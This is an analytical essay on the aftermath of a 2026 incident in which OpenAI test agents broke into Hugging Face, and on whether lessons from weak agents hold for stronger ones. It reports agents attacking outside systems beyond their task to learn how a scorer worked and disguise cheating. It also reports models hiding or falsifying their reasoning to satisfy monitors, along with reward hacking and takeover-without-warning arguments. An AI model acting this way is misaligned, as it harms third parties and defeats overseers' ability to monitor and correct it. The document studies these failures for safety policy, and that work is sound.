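Staff could detect the problem and, it seems, stop the test, but that was not enough. McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, defines control more strictly. Somebody must be able to notice that something is badly wrong, object to the decision, halt the system and undo its effects, and must also stand to lose by failing to act. McKee argues that organisations give control away, one delegation at a time, until nobody can refuse. OpenAI may have had earlier chances to refuse. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating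 ambition*, cites a New York Times report that executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the hacking began.

Hindsight makes these signs look clearer than they were. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar alerts its staff investigated that spring and found harmless. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether the decision of 27 June was careless or the usual response to an ordinary alert. The damaged O-rings, likewise, could be understood only by comparing them with the undamaged ones.

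### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. It also lists changes that the company attributes to the incident, which is the most direct evidence of influence in the record.

OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and testing that involves tools. When the monitors raise a very severe alert, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

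On 27 June the test continued because nobody thought it had to stop. Under the new 30-minute rule, a severe alert stops the test unless someone can show that nothing is wrong. The rule would probably have made a difference in June if the system had graded the alert as severe.

OpenAI is also now training its models to stop or ask for help when a task looks impossible. The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the intrusion. The agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded them for getting results in unintended ways.

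Much of this consisted of safeguards that OpenAI already had but applied to its own tests only after the failure. It had been monitoring the reasoning of the agents its staff used for most internal coding, but not that of the agents in this test. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is somewhat generous because the company had used what it knew about the incident to improve the monitors. It also found that using ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

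Even here, the incident was only one reason for the pause in reinforcement learning that OpenAI announced in August. The company says it was strengthening its safeguards partly because of its next model, Astra, whose abilities would have called for some of the same measures anyway.

### Letters and subpoenas

Within two weeks of OpenAI's statement, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a cybersecurity subcommittee of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) asked the company for a briefing. In their letter, dated 31 July and announced on 3 August, they expressed concern that the models had escaped and that OpenAI had seemingly failed to notice in real time.

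The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen colleagues, all Republicans, wrote a much harsher letter on 3 August. They told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records and protect whistleblowers. They also listed warnings that had appeared in the press, including earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected, and asked the company to stop this kind of hacking test until it could show it was able to run one responsibly.

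OpenAI had already blocked the particular test on 20 July, so the letter can't have caused that. A lasting ban on all such tests would also prevent developers from finding out before release what their models could do for a criminal.

*House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that on 10 August, 29 House members asked OpenAI for its logs, and 22 wrote to Anthropic about its cases. Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who led them, called OpenAI's reply insufficient in September, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August, and California sued in November.

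These officials all named the incident, so its influence on them is well documented, but they relied on an early account of it. The fifteen attorneys general wrote that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal an answer key, which was roughly what OpenAI had said in July. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' records and found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate.

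OpenAI added that its own scorer didn't check how an agent had found the answer, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results. This correction makes the incident no less serious, and arguably more so, because agents that hide their cheating are harder to supervise than agents that cheat openly. But it changes what a developer should fix. Officials who had waited for the full account would have asked better questions, but fewer people would have been paying attention by then.

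### Influence or mere sequence

If an AI policy cites the July incident, that is good evidence that the incident influenced it, though politicians also cite events to support things they already wanted. Similar wording is weaker evidence, and the fact that a policy came later is hardly evidence at all.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September falls in between. The six companies that signed it promised internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. They also agreed to ensure that their models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects that promise about hacking and access to the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Basu similarly presents the accord as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures.

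Neither reporter quotes any mention of Hugging Face in the accord. But the clause closely fits the summer's incidents, and companies would have had less reason to include it a year earlier, so the incidents probably had some influence. The result was modest, since the accord creates no legal duties and Trump said AI companies should police themselves.

The case that the July intrusion prompted an earlier agreement is weaker. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that leading AI companies and the government settled on a voluntary framework for frontier models at a White House meeting on 4 August, the day after the two letters became public. A presidential order had already called for such a framework in June, before the intrusion, so the intrusion may have hurried the meeting along without being the reason for it.

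Congress had several AI bills before it by December. One draft, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Hugging Face's situation fits that description fairly well, but lawyers were discussing the problem long before July, so the resemblance doesn't establish where the provision came from.

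Britain's proposal of 30 November seems to owe more to other events. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told MPs that nations must agree that humans should always keep control of AI. Byrne's transcript of the exchange, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), shows that he began with a letter from the UK AI Security Institute about companies using AI to build their next models. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he also cited evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before. Byrne, who questioned him, thought he had taken many of his principles from a parliamentary report published a fortnight earlier. The letter, the cyberattack and the report explain the timing well enough without Hugging Face, although the summer's incidents may have added to the unease.

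The clearest effect outside government was on other developers. Anthropic searched its records because of what had happened at OpenAI, and found cases it might otherwise have missed. Replit's accident in 2025 had no comparable effect on Railway. The difference may be that Anthropic ran similar tests to OpenAI's and could see that the same thing might have happened to it.

### Did people misread the event?

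The journalist Eoin Higgins thinks the reaction was mostly panic. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026), he argues that OpenAI had failed to restrict its agents properly and that they then took a logical path to an outside server. He says talk of rogue agents repeats the industry's own advertising about the power of its products, and cites commentators who described the agents as founding societies or even civilisations.

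Higgins is right that people made the decisive mistakes. Staff left safeguards off, missed signs and let the test continue, and a phrase such as "rogue AI" can distract from what they did. His complaint about the evidence is also fair, because OpenAI set the limits of the outside investigation.

Other parts of his argument are less convincing. He writes that the agents were coordinating as instructed, but OpenAI says it had not enabled communication between agents on these tasks. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised, and a few declined to take part. The agents had gone well beyond their task, whether or not they had formed a society. The event is also still a warning even though containment was poor. If ordinary human error is enough to let agents attack another company, developers should expect it to happen again.

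His objection does expose a weakness in relying on authority. OpenAI's first statement, in July, called the incident "unprecedented" (OpenAI, 2026), and a spokesperson soon told Fortune (2026) that it marked an important moment for AI safety. A company that describes an incident this way draws attention to a danger, but also to how capable its models are, and it gets to suggest the lesson. In OpenAI's first statement, the head of Hugging Face concluded that every defender should have broad access to AI. The House subcommittee likewise noted that safeguards on models can get in the way of people investigating an attack. So the incident helped both people who wanted tighter limits on AI and people who wanted defenders to have more access to it.

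Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle ground between the AI safety and cybersecurity communities. They are skeptical that superintelligence is about to escape, but they accept that the summer's incidents intensified concern and helped warnings about existential risk reach a broader public. Their skepticism makes this admission fairly strong evidence that public opinion moved.

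### Focusing events in other industries

A focusing event, in political science, is a sudden, harmful event that draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997), and found that their political effects depend heavily on whether organised groups are ready to use the event to press for change.

The best-known example is the wreck of the tanker Exxon Valdez off Alaska in March 1989. Congress had already argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills. It passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, drawing largely on proposals that predated the spill. The spill mainly made it harder for legislators to keep disagreeing about them.

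Cyberattacks show how much visible disruption affects whether a failure works as a warning. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security world. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier. The company shut down its pipeline as a precaution, and drivers queued for petrol across the southeastern United States. This attack was less technically impressive than the Ukrainian one but disrupted more people's daily lives, and within about three weeks the US government ordered pipeline operators to report cyberattacks.

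By this standard, the Hugging Face incident was a weak focusing event. It caused no queues, and hardly anyone outside the industry used the systems that the agents broke into. Officials mostly turned to powers they already had, such as subpoenas and consumer-protection law. OpenAI, by contrast, had the monitors ready to use and extended them within weeks.

Almost all of the fifty older safety mechanisms in McKee's review began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others, which gives some reason to take such small steps seriously. OpenAI's 30-minute limit could be such a rule, provided other developers copy it and OpenAI keeps to it when a pause becomes expensive.

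### Scoring the explanations

Three of the events are documented well enough to compare. The comparison uses six of the eight conditions. It omits whether the event happened, since all three did, and whether it came in time, since nobody can yet say. The scores below are judgements, and another reader might score several differently.

| Condition | Claude Code campaign | Mexican breaches | Hugging Face |
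|---|---|---|---|
| Visceral | Weakly | Partly, given whose records were stolen | Partly, as a strange and detailed story |
| Sudden | Yes, as news | No, they went on for about three months | Yes |
| Unexpected | Partly | Partly | Yes for the public, less so for OpenAI |
| Attributed to AI | Yes, with human hackers | Yes, with a human hacker | Yes, with no human attacker |
| Backlash | Little | Little | Some |
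| Response ready | Unclear | Unclear | Yes inside OpenAI, partly elsewhere |
| Someone with authority stressed it | Yes | No | Yes |
| What followed | One shared hearing | Little | Changes at OpenAI, letters, a subpoena and a lawsuit |

The eight conditions fit the cases fairly well, since Hugging Face meets the most of them and had the largest effect. But part of that fit is circular, in the way Branwen described. Backlash is one of the conditions for a response, but letters from angry officials count as both backlash and response, so anyone who scores that condition after the event already knows the result.

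The lack of an authoritative source explains why the Mexican breaches got so little attention. But Anthropic announced the Claude Code campaign prominently, and it still led to only one hearing. A major developer's backing may help an event get attention, but it isn't enough.

Having someone to blame may matter more. In the Claude Code campaign and the Mexican breaches, people could blame the hackers. The Hugging Face incident had a victim but no human attacker, and the company responsible was American, famous and easy to subpoena. Mythos Preview's escape in April had no attacker either, but it also had no obvious victim to complain. This explanation fits all four cases, but it was devised to fit them, so the fit is weak evidence.

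There are too few recorded events to choose confidently between these accounts. An event can meet or fail each of the eight conditions, which allows 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and half a dozen events can cover at most six of them. A fairer test would be to score the next incident against the conditions on the day it is disclosed, before anyone knows who will respond.

The hopeful view that no disaster is needed has some support so far. The intrusion at Hugging Face killed nobody and caused limited damage, yet it changed how OpenAI runs its tests and led Anthropic to examine its own. It has not led to a halt in the development of stronger models, the response to a warning that the paper on the eight conditions calls for, and by early December 2026 it had not produced a federal law.

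## Whether lessons from weak agents hold for strong ones

By early December 2026, legislators, insurers and users had formed their views of AI agents from systems that developers were already replacing. Rules and habits that take a year to form will apply mainly to the replacements, so early exposure is much less useful if its lessons fit only the older agents. OpenAI's premise is that successive systems fail in similar ways, which implies that most lessons carry over. Some do, but others depend heavily on what the older agents could do.

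### Passwords last longer than habits

The lessons below run roughly from the most to the least durable.

| Lesson | Why it works | What a stronger agent could change |
|---|---|---|
| Give each agent a narrow password | The database enforces the limit, whoever logs in | It might find a broader password elsewhere |
| Delay deletions so that people can undo them | The delay is the same for every agent | It might do harm that nobody can undo, such as leaking a file |
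| Settle who pays for an agent's mistakes | The answer depends on contracts and on what people authorised | It might cause losses larger than anyone can pay |
| Keep agents in a sandbox | The builders blocked the exits they knew about | It might find another exit |
| Check the tasks an agent gets wrong | Users have learned one agent's pattern of errors | It might make different errors |
| Test for past failures | The test covers what earlier agents did | It might fail in new ways, or recognise the test |

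An agent whose password only lets it read a shop's database cannot use that password to delete anything, however capable the agent is. But a stronger agent is more likely to find another password that does allow deletion. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it had come across while doing something else. A company that leaves such tokens where agents can find them may have no trouble until it uses an agent that is good at searching.

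Liability depends even less on how capable the agent is. Whether Sebastian Heyneman owed the money for his sponsorship depends on what he had authorised, so a court could decide the question in a case involving a fairly weak agent and apply the answer to a much stronger one. The rule stops working when losses exceed what a company owns. The company can't pay more than that, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to avoid a disaster ten times that size.

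Habits of trust go out of date much faster. The user who can check 100 of her agent's 1,000 tasks has learned which 100 are hard. By checking those, she catches 30 of the agent's 48 errors and misses 18. Suppose a better agent makes only 15 errors, five in those hard tasks and ten elsewhere. If she keeps checking the same tasks, she misses ten. That is an improvement, unless she has also begun giving the agent bigger jobs. If the average error now does twice as much harm, the ten she misses do as much harm as 20 of the old ones, which is more than the 18 she missed before.

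Tests built from past failures have the same weakness, and people still have to devise new ones with little help from AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the results useful.

### Why a dangerous AI might give no warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the most important lesson from weak agents won't hold for strong ones. They explain why on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues against building superintelligence.

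*A Closer Look at Before and After* starts from the fact that developers can safely test an AI only while it is too weak to overpower people. The AI that has to behave well is a later one that could overpower them. The tested AI lacked that option, so its good behaviour is evidence about a different situation. The paper compares this to making a colleague the pretend dictator of a town to find out whether he could be trusted to rule the whole country. The townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the job, so he has good reason to behave.

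A developer could try to trick a weaker AI into believing it has a real chance of taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that falls for this differs from one that finds a real escape route and understands it in detail. To apply lessons from the first to the second, the developer needs a theory of how an AI's thinking changes as it becomes more capable, and nobody has tested such a theory.

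In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI able to kill everyone would not bungle the attempt and leave people time to shut it down. Any disaster that people survive will therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker AI, and people may draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist tricked an AI into helping to make a bioweapon, its developer could argue that a smarter model would have seen through the trick. They add that danger may not grow in proportion to ability, since an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet.

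### What repair leaves behind

A related argument is that fixing visible failures leaves hidden ones in place. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that when a model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. They contrast this with NASA's investigation of the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every component, so they could trace the probable cause to a worn wire near a leaking coolant pipe, in a cabin full of pure oxygen.

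Retraining can mislead. Suppose a model has 100 ways of misbehaving, 90 that testers can easily see and 10 that appear only when the model sees no sign that it is being watched. Each round of retraining removes 90% of the visible kind and 5% of the hidden kind.

| | Visible | Hidden | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| After one round | 9 | 9.5 | 51% |
| After two rounds | 0.9 | 9.0 | 91% |

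The total falls by 90%, and the failures that testers see fall by 99%. The model is safer in ordinary use, but nearly all of the remaining danger is hidden from the tests. These percentages are invented, and the outcome depends on them. If retraining removed hidden faults as easily as visible ones, the hidden share would stay at 10%.

Some evidence suggests that real retraining is uneven in this way. In the replays of the British test, newer Claude models did better but also produced more remarks that they might be under evaluation, so the improvement could be real, better concealment or some of each.

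More measurement may not help if nobody knows what the measurements mean. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, also by Yudkowsky and Soares, gives the example of Titan, a submersible that carried tourists to the wreck of the Titanic. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and sensors that the operator, OceanGate, had fitted to the hull recorded a permanent change in strain. The company made several more deep dives, which went well, before the hull imploded in June 2023, killing everyone on board.

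The record of 2026 is somewhat better than this comparison suggests. After the intrusion at Hugging Face, outside researchers corrected the first account of why the agents had attacked, and OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded results that agents got in unintended ways. A developer can fix that cause, but it lies in the training process. Nobody has identified which part of the model was responsible, as NASA's engineers could identify the wire responsible.

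### The reply from continuity

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts part of this argument. His *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) answers Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, which argued that people must get a dangerous AI right on the "first critical try". Christiano agrees that there will be such a try, but he thinks people can learn a lot from experiments and failures before it.

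Christiano's main reason is that slightly weaker systems will come first. Developers constantly train models to do impressive work, so training would favor a model that showed its abilities over one that hid them. People would therefore see AIs do slightly less impressive things before any AI could invent a technology able to defeat humanity. Developers keep training as ability rises, so they don't have to rely on an untested method across one great leap in intelligence. Christiano also thinks researchers can study deception while models are still weak, including cases where a model behaves well only to fool its developers.

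If he is right, agents of intermediate strength should fail in intermediate ways, and so far they have. In 2022 strangers got a Twitter bot to threaten the president. In 2025 an agent deleted a customer's database, and in 2026 agents broke into another company. Mythos 5's false identities in the British test didn't persuade the one maintainer they were meant to fool. Each failure was more serious than the last, and people caught all of them.

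This is good evidence that agents don't go straight from harmless to unstoppable. It is weaker evidence that nothing is hidden, because a failure that nobody noticed would not be on the list. Much then depends on whether agents start trying to conceal things while they are still bad at it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites anonymous sources familiar with the companies' work who say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false account of it to satisfy monitors. If the sources are right, staff can still catch at least some of the concealment. Christiano would expect this sort of halfway stage, but Yudkowsky and Soares would also expect to see it shortly before staff lost the ability to catch concealment.

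Christiano is less reassuring about how people will respond. He thinks there may be no clear alarm, and that companies can probably build valuable products without solving the underlying problem, so failures in the market won't force them to solve it. He also expects little time between weak AI systems and very strong ones. His reply is a reason to study weak agents closely, but not to think that selling them will be enough.

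### Five doublings in eighteen months

How long a halfway stage lasts depends on the speed of progress. METR measures this with the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put its doubling time at about 3.6 months. Suppose a legislature passes a rule for agents today that takes 18 months to start:

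18 ÷ 3.6 = 5 doublings, and 2⁵ = 32.

If the trend holds, the rule will first apply to agents that can complete tasks 32 times as long as today's agents can. The best public models now manage tasks of up to about 27 hours when the answer can be checked automatically. Tasks 32 times as long would take about 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

The growth rate is more certain than the task lengths. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time never moved by as much as 10%. The task lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10% error in the doubling time would still change the factor of 32 to anything from about 23 to 47.

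A task 32 times as long also does not require 32 times the ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, so recent doublings in the length of tasks AI can complete probably represent real progress.

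A more basic objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about real work inside the companies. His reconstruction of the trend puts the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate, which works out at about 12 minutes. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. If the length of real tasks that agents can complete doubled only every 7.2 months, it would double two and a half times over the period of the 18-month rule, growing about sixfold.

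The trend could also speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The 3.6-month doubling time may already reflect some of that speedup. If it halved to 1.8 months, 18 months would hold ten doublings, a factor of 1,024.

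Nobody should plan around a number like that, but a factor of six is enough to cause trouble for someone writing a rule. A legal duty to be able to cut off an agent's access within an hour would probably still make sense after several doublings, but a list of approved tests might not. California's threshold of 10^26 computing operations has a similar problem if matching any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper, as Helen Toner argues.

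### How late each lesson arrives

The delays vary greatly between areas. The last column below shows how much METR's task length would grow if a similar lesson took as long to learn starting now, assuming that length doubles every 3.6 months.

| Area | What took the time | Delay | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Replit and Railway fixing their own products | Days | Almost none |
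| Users' trust | Reaching 750 sessions with a coding agent, at five per working day | About 7 months | 4 times |
| Permissions | Railway still lacking a safeguard after Replit's accident | 9 months | 6 times |
| Incident reporting | First public summary due under California's SB 53, after the law took effect | 12 months | 10 times |
| Liability | The EU's product liability directive, from adoption to use | About 2 years | 100 times |
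| Insurance | Collecting 3,000 policy-years from 1,200 customers | 30 months | 320 times |
| Security | Prompt injection, from its naming to the developers' joint guidance | 45 months | 5,800 times |

The largest factors show only that an institution this slow can't assume anything about the agents it will eventually deal with, and they are not forecasts.

A long delay does the most harm when the lesson depends on the agent's ability. The guidance on prompt injection came very late, but its advice to limit an agent's tools and access is about as useful for a strong agent as for a weak one. The European directive is similar, for the harms it covers. Insurance claims both come late and go out of date, so some researchers would price cover from action logs and tests instead.

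Users are in between. If a habit takes seven months to form and the length of tasks agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months, users' judgement is always about two doublings behind. Releasing agents in small steps makes each step easier to adjust to, but doesn't let users catch up.

### When delay loses practice

The delays suggest that some of this practice is more valuable than the rest. The overhang argument, that holding agents back leaves society to face a bigger jump later, doesn't account for this difference.

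Suppose developers release a new agent at every doubling for 18 months. The public adjusts to five twofold steps, but the new rule arrives only after the last one. If developers instead keep training and release nothing until the end, the rule is ready on the day of release, but the public faces the whole 32-fold jump at once.

Gradual release is better if the danger is a mistake like booking a hotel room for the wrong week. The losses are small, users find out about them, and developers can fix many of the causes within days. People who missed those 18 months would have to learn from larger mistakes. Holding agents back looks better if the danger is that an agent will break into strangers' computers, and the missing protection is a liability rule or a second set of controls that takes a year to build.

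Courts and legislatures lose little practice when a stronger model is held back. They need disputes to practice on, but disputes over weak agents will often do, and tens of millions of people already use weak agents. A judge can still decide who pays when last year's model books the wrong room. Society would lose knowledge of how the stronger model fails, though some of that knowledge will be out of date within months.

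The extra time is useful only if somebody uses it, and an institution that acts only after a loss would waste it. Developers knew about prompt injection for years before they agreed on guidance. The EU has postponed its core rules for high-risk systems by 16 months, which gives regulators time to prepare but also leaves those systems without the rules for longer.

Slowing training helps more than holding back releases. If the doubling time rose from 3.6 to 7.2 months, the 18-month rule would arrive after a sixfold increase whether or not the public had access in the meantime, and users' habits would be one doubling behind instead of two. But a slowdown has to be long, and competitors have to join it. OpenAI's two-week pause in August lasted about an eighth of the current doubling time.

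### Keeping the strongest models inside

In November 2026, Axios reported a debate that could end society's chance to learn about the strongest AI from public use. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely make their most powerful unreleased models public. Some people wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. OpenAI told Axios it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

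Keeping the strongest agents internal would protect the public from criminals who would use them and from its own misplaced trust in them, but the agents themselves could still harm outsiders. Unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

A policy of internal use only could also produce the overhang that is hardest to defend, in which the public keeps practising with weaker agents while companies use stronger ones to build the next generation. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a naive extrapolation of the acceleration at Anthropic leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of the company. Even if that extrapolation is far too fast, the policy would not change the pace of development,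 but it would exclude most of the people who might notice a problem.

One compromise is to let outsiders use the strongest models only through products for particular fields, such as science and mathematics. Users would then learn something about strong agents in jobs with narrow permissions, where insurers also find agents easiest to price. They would learn little about a general assistant with access to someone's mail and bank account.

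Outside evaluators could report some of what the public would no longer see, but their access has limits. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern if speed is part of the danger. So a legislator can read the conclusions but can't check them, and an engineer at another company can't use the details to look for the same fault.

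If the strongest agents stayed inside the companies that built them, the public would hear about most of their failures only when a company chose to publish them or an outsider noticed the damage. Current law would not change this, since California's reporting thresholds were too high to cover even the attack on Hugging Face, according to a state official.
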